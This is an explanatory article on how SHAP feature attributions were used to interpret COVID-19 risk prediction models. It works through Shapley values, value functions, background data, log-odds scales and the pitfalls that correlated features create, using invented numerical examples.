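# Were SHAP explanations applied responsibly to COVID-19 risk models?

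## What are COVID-19 risk models, and how can the use of their explanations be judged?

A COVID-19 risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability of a health outcome, such as a positive test, an intensive-care admission or a death, for one person or place. Researchers built hundreds of them from early 2020 on, while tests, hospital beds and staff were short and doctors were still learning how the disease progressed. Many of the models were too complicated for anyone to see why one patient's estimate was high and another's low, so research teams often explained the predictions with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. SHAP splits a single prediction into a contribution from each input. How a doctor or health ministry can use these contributions depends on the kind of model and the question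 they want answered.

### What the models are for

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a running review of this literature. Its final update, from 2022, covers 731 new models or validations of models. Of these, 125 were for diagnosing the infection (75 used medical images), 593 were for predicting outcomes in confirmed patients, and only 13 were for identifying people in the general population at increased risk.

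Some models predict whether a person will test positive. *Machine learning-based prediction of COVID-19 diagnosis based on symptoms* (Zoabi, Deri-Rozov and Shomron, 2021) describes a model for deciding who should get a scarce laboratory test first. It uses eight binary inputs: sex, age 60 or over, known contact with an infected person, cough, fever, sore throat, shortness of breath and headache. Using nationwide testing records released by the Israeli Ministry of Health, the researchers trained the model on 51,831 people tested in the last ten days of March 2020 and evaluated it on 47,401 people tested the following week.

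Other models predict severe illness or death. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (Barda, Riesel and colleagues, 2020) describes one built for Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli healthcare organisation, before the team had data on any COVID-19 patients. They used the records of about a million members to predict severe respiratory infection or sepsis as a stand-in outcome, then adjusted the predictions to published COVID-19 fatality rates. Care providers phoned members whose predicted risk of death was 10% or more. If one of these members caught COVID-19 and seemed well enough to stay out of hospital, the physician reconsidered whether to admit them.

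A smaller group of models compares places or periods. Zhou, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Country-specific determinants for COVID-19 case fatality rate and response strategies*, modelled the case fatality rate, the share of confirmed cases who die, in 156 countries from January 2020 to January 2022. Their 35 candidate inputs included vaccination coverage, hospital beds and trust in journalists. Models like this are for policymakers, who will want to know what to change, rather than for triaging patients. Wynants and colleagues excluded studies of transmission and fatality rates from their review, so their count can't be used to estimate how many such models exist.

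### From features to a predicted risk

A feature is one input of a model. In the Israeli testing model, one feature is whether a person has a fever. A feature doesn't have to be a fact about the body. In the Clalit model, a missing blood result also carries information about a patient's risk, presumably because doctors order some tests only for people they worry about.

Most of the models that matter here add up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p. In the testing data, 8.5% of all 99,232 people tested positive, a log-odds of about −2.4. Among the 5,507 with a known contact, 74% did, a log-odds of about +1.0. Knowing only about the contact therefore raises the log-odds by 3.4. Adding to the log-odds never takes the probability past 0% or 100%. But the scale can mislead, because the same increase in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Adding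 1 takes a person from 50% to 73%, but takes a person at 1% only to 2.7%.

The models in this literature are usually gradient-boosted trees, commonly built with XGBoost or LightGBM. A decision tree is a short series of questions that ends in a number. The software fits one small tree, then fits another to correct the remaining errors, and repeats. The prediction is the sum of the trees' numbers and a starting value. In an invented example, the starting value is −2.4, a tree that asks about contact adds 2.0 for yes, and a tree that asks about fever adds 1.0 for yes and subtracts 0.2 for no. A contact with a fever ends at +0.6, which converts to a risk of 65%, and a contact without one ends at −0.6, or 35%.

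Two measures of prediction quality are the AUROC and calibration. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Zoabi and colleagues report 0.90, which means that a random person who tested positive has a higher score than a random person who tested negative nine times in ten. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 5% risk of death, about ten of them should die. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would make the risks too low but leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Barda and colleagues' starting model underestimated the risk of death from COVID-19, and adjusting it to published fatality rates markedly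 improved its calibration.

### Why researchers wanted explanations

Anyone can follow two trees by hand, but real models often have hundreds, each with several questions in a row. The effect of fever in one tree may depend on the answer to the previous question, about contact. Reading the trees one by one therefore doesn't explain the model's output.

Giuste, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics*, reviewed 151 papers and argued that this lack of transparency had greatly limited what AI achieved against COVID-19. Clinicians hesitate to trust a number that nobody can explain, and developers cannot tell whether a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a quirk of one hospital's data. *Performance and explainability of feature selection-boosted tree-based classifiers for COVID-19 detection* called explainable AI "urgently needed"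 in COVID-19 studies. That view is open to dispute, because Wynants and colleagues found that the most common faults were samples that were too small and poor evaluation, which explanations cannot fix.

SHAP suited risk modelling during the pandemic because it has a fast version for boosted trees and breaks down each patient's prediction by feature. Averaging these breakdowns across patients gives a ranking of features for the whole model. SHAP has since become close to a default in health research. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of models that link lifestyle to health, 21 of the 22 studies with an explanation method used SHAP.

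### Three questions that look alike

Suppose a model uses the number of earlier hospital stays as a feature and predicts that a patient has a high risk of dying of COVID-19. Someone who asks why may want to know any of three things.

A reader can ask three questions about a feature in a risk model, such as a patient's number of earlier hospital stays. The first is how much the feature contributed to the model's prediction for that patient. This answer describes the model, and it would be just as exact if the model predicted nonsense. The second is how the feature and the outcome are associated in the data. Among the 4,179 COVID-19 patients on whom Barda and colleagues tested their predictions, those who died had an average of 0.67 earlier hospital stays, compared with 0.11 for survivors. The third is what would happen to the patient if the feature were different. In *Data science is science's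 second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) illustrate the difference between the second and third questions with the same feature in patients with heart failure. Earlier hospitalisation may predict death well, but nobody would stop hospitalising people to save lives.

Even when no one makes a causal claim, SHAP values that describe a model can differ from SHAP values that describe the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a simple model of five-year mortality to a US health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. One way of calculating SHAP gave body mass index no credit, which is correct as a description of the model. Another gave it some credit because it is correlated with features the model used, which is correct as a description of the data.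 Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. This seems right, provided that researchers choose knowingly and tell their readers which method they used.

Changing a model's input is also different from changing a person. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues set loan applicants' features to the average value one at a time, in the order SHAP suggested. The predicted log-odds of default fell. This is useful to an applicant who wants the bank's model to approve them, but it doesn't show whether they would actually become more likely to repay.

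### Confounders, mediators and colliders

An association in the data can differ from a causal effect for several reasons, three of which are common in COVID-19 research.

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. Age, for example, raises the risk of both high blood pressure and death from COVID-19. In *OpenSAFELY*, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) analysed the records of 17 million English adults and found that people aged 80 and over died of COVID-19 at about twenty times the rate of people in their fifties. High blood pressure would therefore be associated with death from COVID-19 even if it did no harm.

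A mediator is a step on the causal path from a feature to the outcome. Smoking damages the lungs, and damaged lungs may make COVID-19 deadlier. In a model that included lung disease and all the other conditions, Williamson and colleagues found that current smokers had a lower death rate than people who had never smoked, with a hazard ratio (the ratio of the two rates) of 0.89. Adjusting for lung disease had removed from the estimate a good part of the harm that smoking might do. When the model included only age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, the ratio was 1.07, a difference that chance could explain. Williamson and colleagues warned readers against taking their estimates as causal effects.

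A collider is a common effect of two things, and selecting people by it creates a false association between them. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simplified account of testing in Britain in early 2020, in which health workers were tested whatever their symptoms and other people only if they were ill enough for hospital. In an invented example, 120 of 1,000 infected health workers fall severely ill, compared with 100 of 1,000 other infected people, so health workers are at slightly higher risk. Among those tested, however, 12% of the health workers are severely ill, compared with all of the others. Health work then seems to protect people, but only because of who was tested.

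A prediction model doesn't need to avoid any of this. Griffith and colleagues point out that confounding can improve a prediction, because a feature that is only correlated with the real cause still carries information about the outcome. They also note that researchers use "risk factor" for both causes and predictors, which makes it easy to confuse the two.

*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states that "High predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect". Hernán and colleagues explain that prediction requires inputs, outputs and a measure of how well the inputs map to the outputs. Estimating a causal effect also requires knowing which variables are confounders, which cannot be learned from the data alone. Their example is smoking in pregnancy and infant death. Birthweight is an excellent predictor of infant death, but smoking lowers birthweight, and adjusting for birthweight makes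 smoking appear beneficial for small babies. Randomly assigning a treatment avoids most of this problem. Without randomisation, causal estimates depend on expert assumptions that cannot be fully tested.

### Five checks

Five checks apply these distinctions to a single study. No standards body issued them, and formal reporting guidelines are broader, but the checks are few enough to apply to every study in the same way.

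1. The SHAP plot explains the same model, and the same outcome, as the study's conclusions.
2. The study states how it calculated the SHAP values: the value function (the rule for what the model predicts when it has only some of the features), the background data (the people whose values stand in for the missing ones) and the output scale.
3. The researchers examined how strongly their features correlate, and considered what this does to the SHAP values.
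4. Claims stay with the model, as in "age raised the predicted risk", unless a causal design supports more.
5. The researchers validated the model for its intended use, on people like those it would serve.

A study may meet some criteria and fail others. If it doesn't report how it calculated its SHAP values, they may still be sound, but readers can't tell.

Readers can easily attribute a SHAP plot to the wrong model. Barda and colleagues' published plot describes their starting model, which predicts severe respiratory infection or sepsis, as the caption makes clear. Clalit, however, used the adjusted predictions. Presenting the plot as showing what drives COVID-19 deaths therefore misstates both the model and the outcome.

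Differences in the scale of SHAP values are a less obvious problem. *Prediction of individual COVID-19 diagnosis using baseline demographics and lab data* shows SHAP values for four models in one figure, using log-odds for the three tree-based models and probability for the logistic regression. Only the caption, which states the units, warns readers not to compare values directly across the two scales. Correlation between features matters most when the features are blood tests, since several of them often reflect one condition. For example, creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, so SHAP may attribute a patient's risk to one of them or split it between the two.

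*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a recent review of models for a severe gallbladder inflammation, offers a usable rule for wording claims. In one of the studies it covers, a SHAP analysis picked out low potassium or sodium, which 87.7% of the severe cases had, compared with 48.1% of the others. The review recommends calling this a "model-associated predictor" and not a newly discovered risk factor, since it may only reflect how ill the patients already were or when the hospital took the blood.

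Validation comes last in the list, though a reader might start with it. Wynants and colleagues found C indexes (equal to the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) between 0.77 and 0.93 in the sounder studies that developed a model, but only between 0.56 and 0.78 in the sounder studies that tested an existing model on new data. Which new data are suitable depends on how the model will be used. Griffith and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts test results in London. It should do well among people who get tested in the north-east of England, if the same things lead people to get tested there, but it will do worse in the general population, where most people never had a reason to be tested.

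## How does SHAP divide a predicted risk among the features?

SHAP uses a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s to divide a group's joint earnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats a patient's features as the group and divides among them the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

### Shapley's game

A cooperative game consists of players and a rule, v, that gives the payoff of every possible group of players. Game theorists call these groups coalitions, including the empty group and the full group. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in payoff when the player joins it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

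Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose Ana alone would earn the company 10, Ben alone 20, and the two together 50. If Ana arrives first, she adds 10 and Ben then adds 40. If Ben arrives first, he adds 20 and Ana then adds 30. Averaged over the two orders, Ana adds 20 and Ben adds 30, which add up to the full 50.

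For any number of players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, |S| is the size of coalition S, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is player i's marginal contribution to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that i finds exactly the members of S already there if all the players arrive in random order. The players can arrive in n! orders. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and everyone else can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two.

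### Three properties and one solution

A risk model normally needs an input for every feature, so it has no output for "age and sex only". To treat the model as a game, someone first has to choose a value function that supplies such outputs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the form that an explanation should take. They call it an additive feature attribution:

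g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if its feature is known and 0 if not. The number φ₀ is the base value, and every other φ is the attribution of one feature. Several older explanation methods have this form, and Lundberg and Lee asked which attributions would satisfy three properties.

Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions add up exactly to the model's output for this patient. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. The term does not refer to gaps in medical records, so a missing blood result can still get a nonzero attribution.

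Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that an older method for trees violates this property. Their first toy model gives a disease score of 80 to people with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Their second adds 10 for a cough, so cough matters more. The older method credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split, using only the tree's own order of splits. For a person with both symptoms, cough's credit falls from 40 to 25, only because the second tree splits on cough first. SHAP averages over both orders, and cough's credit rises from 30 to 35.

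Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy all three properties. But the theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which means that someone has already chosen the value function. Two researchers can explain the same prediction of the same model with different value functions and get different attributions, each satisfying the three properties. A study that defends its SHAP values as the unique fair solution has therefore justified the averaging but not the choice of value function.

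Satisfying the three properties does not by itself make an explanation good. Lundberg and Lee asked volunteers to divide the credit for a "sickness score" that was 5 with either fever or cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. The answers agreed with SHAP much more than with rival methods. In the published reviews from NIPS 2017, which accepted the paper, one reviewer called the claim of superiority contentious because the test cases favoured SHAP. The reviewer's counterexample was a detector in an image model that outputs zero when it finds no match. A person might give every pixel zero credit, while SHAP could give some pixels positive credit and others negative. The reviewer later accepted the revisions. Still, agreement on a two-symptom example is weak evidence that doctors will understand an explanation with forty features.

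### A patient with three risk factors

An invented model shows the whole calculation. It predicts the log-odds of severe COVID-19 from three yes-or-no features, where A is 1 for people aged 60 or over, D is 1 for people with diabetes and M is 1 for men:

f = −5 + 3A + D + 0.5M + A·D

The last term adds 1 for people who are both older and diabetic. In the background data, 20% of people are 60 or over, 10% have diabetes and 50% are men, and the three features are independent. The average prediction, called the base value, is −5 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.02 = −4.03. For an older man with diabetes, f is 0.5, a risk of about 62%. SHAP divides the difference between 0.5 and −4.03, which is 4.53, among the three features.

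The value of each coalition is the average prediction when the patient's known features are fixed and the others vary. If only age is known, for example, the value is −5 + 3 + 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = −1.55.

| Known features | Average log-odds |
|---|---|
| none | −4.03 |
| age | −1.55 |
| diabetes | −2.95 |
| sex | −3.78 |
| age and diabetes | 0.25 |
| age and sex | −1.30 |
| diabetes and sex | −2.70 |
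| all three | 0.50 |

Age adds 2.48 to the empty coalition (from −4.03 to −1.55) and to sex alone, and 3.20 to diabetes alone and to diabetes and sex together. With the weights from the formula, its SHAP value is 1/3 × 2.48 + 1/6 × 2.48 + 1/6 × 3.20 + 1/3 × 3.20 = 2.84. Diabetes adds 1.08 to coalitions without age and 1.80 to those with it, so its SHAP value is 1.44. Being male adds 0.25 to every coalition. The empty coalition's value and the three SHAP values sum to the model's output, −4.03 + 2.84 + 1.44 + 0.25 = 0.50.

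SHAP splits the interaction between age and diabetes equally. Whichever feature is added second contributes 0.72 more than it would have if added first. Each is second in half of the orders, so each receives 0.36 from the interaction. The amount split is (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72 rather than 1 because SHAP measures from the average, which already includes some people who are older or diabetic.

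A single SHAP value doesn't show this sharing, so Lundberg, Erion and Lee also define SHAP interaction values, which list the shared part separately. For this patient they are 2.48 for age alone, 1.08 for diabetes alone, 0.25 for sex, and 0.72 for age and diabetes together. From the SHAP value of 1.44 for diabetes, a reader can't tell that part of it depends on the patient's age. For a diabetic under 60, the same model's SHAP value for diabetes is only 0.99.

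Local accuracy guarantees only that the SHAP values add up to the prediction when all the features are known. They need not match the model's average output when only some are known. For example, adding age's 2.84 to the base value gives −1.19, but the model's average for people known only to be older is −1.55. The gap can be much larger in complicated models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted* (2026) measured how well an additive explanation fitted a model's outputs for partial inputs on a language task. The median R² in log-odds, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.333.

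### What the model predicts when a feature is unknown

Lundberg and Lee define the value of a coalition as a conditional expectation, E[f(z) | z_S]. This is the average prediction among people who share the patient's known values, z_S, so the unknown features vary as they do among those people. SHAP with this value function is called conditional or observational SHAP.

The average is hard to calculate because few people in a dataset may match the patient. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that hardly anyone will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the average may rest on the patient alone. Lundberg and Lee therefore simplify in two steps, first assuming that the features are independent. The unknown values can then come from anyone in the background data, whether or not that person resembles the patient. SHAP with this value function is called marginal or interventional SHAP. "Interventional"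 here means changing the model's inputs, not intervening on the patient.

Lundberg and Lee also assume that the model is linear. Researchers can then replace the average of many predictions with one prediction for average inputs, f([z_S, E[z_S̄]]), where z_S̄ stands for the unknown features.

In the invented example, all of these methods give the same log-odds, because the features are independent and feeding the model a person who is "10% diabetic" and "50% male" happens to give the right average. This shortcut fails for probabilities. People known only to be 60 or over have an average risk of 19.2%, but the model gives the averaged person 17.5%. If diabetes were more common in older people, conditional and marginal SHAP would also differ.

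Some analysts replace each unknown feature with one fixed reference value instead of values from a whole set of people. According to *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), this can create unrealistic cases and misleading attributions. In an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, a linear model has a reference of zero for every feature, and being male gets an attribution of 0 or −10 depending only on which sex is coded as zero.

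### Kernel SHAP, Linear SHAP and TreeSHAP

The exact formula uses the value of every coalition. Three features have 8 coalitions, but the 35 candidate inputs in Zhou and colleagues' country model would have about 34 billion. Software therefore either samples coalitions or uses the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

Kernel SHAP samples, and it works with any model. It draws a number of coalitions, fills in the unknown features from the background data, runs the model on each and fits the additive formula to the results by weighted linear regression. The fitted coefficients are the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee proved that this recovers the Shapley values if a coalition of size |S| has the weight

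(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions count most. With 15 features, a coalition of one has about 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven. This makes sense, since a feature's effect is easiest to see when it is the only one known or the only one unknown. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the SHAP values to add up to the prediction.

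Kernel SHAP samples coalitions of features, so two runs on the same prediction can give slightly different answers. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model evaluations than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared sampling methods on boosted trees and found that a refined version of Kernel SHAP did best with 10 and with 79 features, but other methods did better with 280.

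Linear SHAP needs no sampling. For a linear model with weights w and independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

which is the weight times the distance between the patient's value and the average. Lundberg and Lee's paper prints the base value here as b, the model's intercept. That can't be right in general. Take the invented model without its interaction term, f = −5 + 3A + D + 0.5M. The older diabetic man now has a log-odds of −0.5, and his SHAP values are 2.4, 0.9 and 0.25, or 3.55 in total. Starting from b = −5, they lead to −1.45. Starting from the average prediction, −4.05, they lead to −0.5, as local accuracy requires. The base value is the average prediction, b + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ], and it equals b only if the weighted averages of the features cancel out, for instance when every feature has a mean of zero. The paper's own general definition of the base value,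 E[f(z)], agrees with this.

One of the NIPS reviewers asked why SHAP's explanation of a model with 0/1 features didn't match the model's weights. SHAP measures from the average person rather than from zero, so the absence of a risk factor also gets an attribution. In the full invented model, a woman under 60 without diabetes has SHAP values of −0.61 for age, −0.11 for diabetes and −0.25 for sex.

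Most COVID-19 studies used boosted trees, so TreeSHAP is the form of SHAP that matters most for them. It calculates exact values for each tree and adds them up. Lundberg, Erion and Lee used it to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP has two versions, which use different value functions.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no separate background data. Suppose a tree splits first on whether the patient is 60 or over and then, in the older branch, on diabetes. If age is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training patients in each, say 20% older and 80% younger. If diabetes is known, it follows the branch that matches the patient. This only roughly approximates conditional SHAP, because the older branch keeps its 20% weight even if most people with diabetes are older. Chen, Covert and colleagues therefore class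 this version as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP, though it gives the same answer every time.

The other version uses background data and gives marginal SHAP. For each background person, it computes exact Shapley values using hybrids that take some answers from the patient and the rest from that person, then averages the values over all the background people. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) used 200 background people. The only sampling error comes from the choice of background people, but the running time grows with their number.

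A researcher can switch between these versions without noticing. According to the SHAP software's documentation, the current default setting, "auto", uses the background-data version if the researcher supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Readers therefore can't tell which value function a study used if it reports only that it used TreeSHAP.

### From single patients to charts

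To describe a whole model instead of one prediction, researchers calculate the values for many people and plot them together.

The simplest chart is a bar chart of the mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of a feature's attribution regardless of its sign. Across the whole invented population, the means are 0.99 for age, 0.25 for sex and 0.22 for diabetes. Sex ranks above diabetes, although diabetes adds between 0.99 and 1.44 for people who have it and being male adds only 0.25. Diabetes ranks last because 90% of people don't have it, and the mean depends on both how much a feature matters and how many people it matters for.

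The beeswarm plot, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced as the SHAP summary plot, separates the two. Each feature has a row, and each person is one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for a low feature value to red for a high one. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. In the invented population, the row for sex would have two equal clumps, at −0.25 and +0.25. The row for diabetes would have a large blue clump just below zero and a few red dots far to the right. In a model of 20-year mortality in US adults, Lundberg and colleagues found long tails to the right for many medical tests, meaning that features with low overall importance were very important for a few people.

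A dependence plot shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If people with the same feature value have different SHAP values, the model contains an interaction. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the prediction more for younger people than for older ones. The diabetics in the invented population would likewise form two groups by age, at 0.99 and 1.44.

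### Log-odds are not percentage points

By default, the software explains an XGBoost classifier's log-odds. Being male therefore has a SHAP value of 0.25 for every man in the invented population, but the change in risk this represents varies from man to man. For the older diabetic man, it is the difference between 56% and 62%, or 6 percentage points. For a man under 60 without diabetes, it is the difference between 0.86% and 1.10%, about a quarter of a percentage point.

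The base value also needs care because, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes, the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. In the invented population, the base value of −4.03 converts to a risk of 1.7%, but the average risk is 4.7% because a few people at high risk pull the average up. Reporting the converted value as the average risk would understate it by almost two-thirds.

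Researchers can ask for SHAP values in probabilities instead. For boosted trees this requires the version that uses background data, while Kernel SHAP can work on either scale. In log-odds, the older diabetic man's attribution for age is about twice that for diabetes. In probabilities, age gets 31 percentage points, diabetes 24 and sex 3. The ranking for the whole population also changes, with diabetes now above sex (mean absolute values of 1.7 and 0.9 points). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found that summary plots in log-odds and in probabilities ranked the same model's features in different orders. Both orders are valid, because log-odds match the way the trees add up evidence and probabilities are closer to what a doctor wants to know.

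### Changing the background data

SHAP values depend on which population the analyst uses for the average. Suppose the analyst replaces the general population with hospital patients, of whom 70% are 60 or over, 30% have diabetes and 60% are men. The model and the patient stay the same, and so does his predicted risk of 62%. The base value rises from −4.0 to −2.1, while his SHAP values fall from 2.8 to 1.1 for age, from 1.4 to 1.3 for diabetes and from 0.25 to 0.2 for sex. Diabetes is now the largest contribution, because his age is less unusual among hospital patients than in the general population.

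Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe using older men as the background to explain why an older man's mortality risk differs from that of other older men. If everyone in the background is 60 or over, age gets no credit, however heavily the model relies on it.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how much SHAP values can depend on the background data, using a model that adds up its four inputs. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, a background of zeros gives SHAP values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A background of 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10 gives a base value of 20.36 and SHAP values of −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. All four SHAP values change sign, but in both cases the SHAP values and the base value add up to the model's output of 10, after rounding.

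The size of the background also matters. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background sets gave more stable SHAP values and rankings in deep learning models. Features at the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than those in the middle. The study recommends using as much background data as the computer can handle and making sure it represents the whole dataset. For the background-data version of TreeSHAP, the software's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows. Even then, according to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), explanations of the same case can differ because of the coalitions sampled, the background rows used or the training of the model. The position of a middle-ranked blood test in a published chart may therefore be partly due to chance.

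## What goes wrong when the features are correlated?

The three features in the invented model of severe COVID-19 were independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP gave the same answer. Real COVID-19 features come in correlated groups. Older people have more chronic disease, and a patient with one raised marker of inflammation usually has others. Some features also overlap because of how they are defined. Girardi, Vagenas and colleagues (2021), in *On the explainability of hospitalization prediction on a large COVID-19 patient dataset*, used the records of 110,996 American patients to predict who would be hospitalized. Their features included both hypoxia and hypoxaemia, two closely related terms for a lack of oxygen, as well as heart disease and coronary heart disease. For each laboratory test they extracted the latest, lowest, highest and average value in every time interval, so a patient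 tested once in an interval has the same number four times.

Marginal SHAP draws on the background data as a whole, while conditional SHAP draws on people who share the patient's known values. When features are correlated, these two groups differ, and the choice between them can determine which feature ranks first.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose X1 is 1 for patients with high C-reactive protein (CRP) and X2 is 1 for patients with high ferritin. Both substances rise with inflammation. Half of all patients have high CRP, half have high ferritin, and 90% of those with high ferritin also have high CRP. The model reads only the CRP result:

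f = 2·X1

For a patient with both, the prediction is 2. The average prediction is 1, so SHAP has 1 to divide.

| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| CRP | 2 | 2 |
| ferritin | 1 | 1.8 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP differ only when ferritin alone is known. Marginal SHAP then fills in CRP with values from all patients, half of whom have high CRP, and gets an average model output of 1. Conditional SHAP uses values only from patients with high ferritin, 90% of whom have high CRP, and gets 1.8.

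In marginal SHAP, CRP adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and ferritin adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 1 and 0. In conditional SHAP, CRP adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.6. Ferritin adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.4. Conditional SHAP therefore gives 40% of the credit to ferritin, which the model does not use.

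Giving ferritin 0.4 seems to break the rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, but it doesn't, because Shapley's rules apply to the game and not to the model. In a game that uses conditional averages, ferritin changes the payoff when it joins the empty coalition, so it is an active player even though the model ignores it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with an even simpler case, in which the two features are always equal. The 0.4 reflects the fact that a doctor who knows only that ferritin is high should expect a prediction of 1.8 rather than 1.

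Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the version that follows the branches of each tree, can give either answer. If the tree splits only on CRP, the algorithm ignores ferritin and returns (1, 0). Now take a tree that splits on ferritin first, then on CRP in both branches, and outputs 2 or 0 according to CRP alone. It makes the same prediction as the first tree for every possible input. But the attribution is now (0.6, 0.4), because when only ferritin is known, the algorithm follows the high-ferritin branch, where 90% of the training patients have high CRP. The attribution therefore depends on the order of the splits in the tree. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) criticizes the tree-based calculation for being unclear about what it assumes about the distribution of the features, and this example supports that criticism.

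### Models that agree on every patient

Now suppose X1 and X2 are always equal, as two codes for the same diagnosis might be. The models 2·X1 and X1 + X2 then both predict 2 for patients with both codes and 0 for patients with neither, so no test on real patients could distinguish the two models.

Marginal SHAP distinguishes the models 2·X1 and X1 + X2. It gives (1, 0) for 2·X1. For X1 + X2, knowing that one code is present gives an average prediction of 1.5, because the other code is present in half of the background data. Each code therefore adds 0.5 in either order, so the SHAP values are (0.5, 0.5). Conditional SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models, because knowing one code reveals the other.

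When two features are identical, a tree gains nothing by splitting on one rather than the other, so column order or a random draw can decide which one it uses. If a ranking by marginal SHAP values puts one blood test at the top and its near-duplicate at the bottom, the gap may reflect this arbitrary choice.

Conditional SHAP has its own problem with duplicates, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives algebraically. The problem shows up in a model that adds 4 to its output only for people who are both older and diabetic, f = 4·A·D, when half the population is older, half is diabetic, and the two are independent. An older diabetic has a prediction of 4 against an average of 1, and SHAP gives age and diabetes 1.5 each. If the analyst adds a second diabetes code that always equals the first,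 conditional SHAP gives age 1.67 and each diabetes code 0.67. The predictions haven't changed for anyone, but age now appears to matter two and a half times as much as either code. Adding the two codes together gives 1.33, which is still less than the original 1.5.

Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in their mortality model. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, the attributions of the other features shrank.

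### Patients who do not exist

Marginal SHAP stays faithful to the model by evaluating it on combinations of features that no real patient has. If the two codes always occur together, half of the hybrids that combine the patient's X1 with a background person's X2 have the first code without the second. The training data contain no such cases, so there is no reason to expect the model's predictions for them to be sensible.

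A third model shows the damage this can do:

f = X1 + X2 + 4·X1·(1 − X2)

The last term is zero for every real patient, so this model gives them the same predictions as the other two. But the hybrids make the term nonzero. When only X1 is known, the average prediction is 3.5, higher than the prediction for any real patient.

| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2·X1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
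| X1 + X2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| X1 + X2 + 4·X1·(1 − X2) | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

A chart of the third model's marginal SHAP values would show the second code lowering the patient's risk, but that effect would come entirely from predictions for combinations of features that no person could have.

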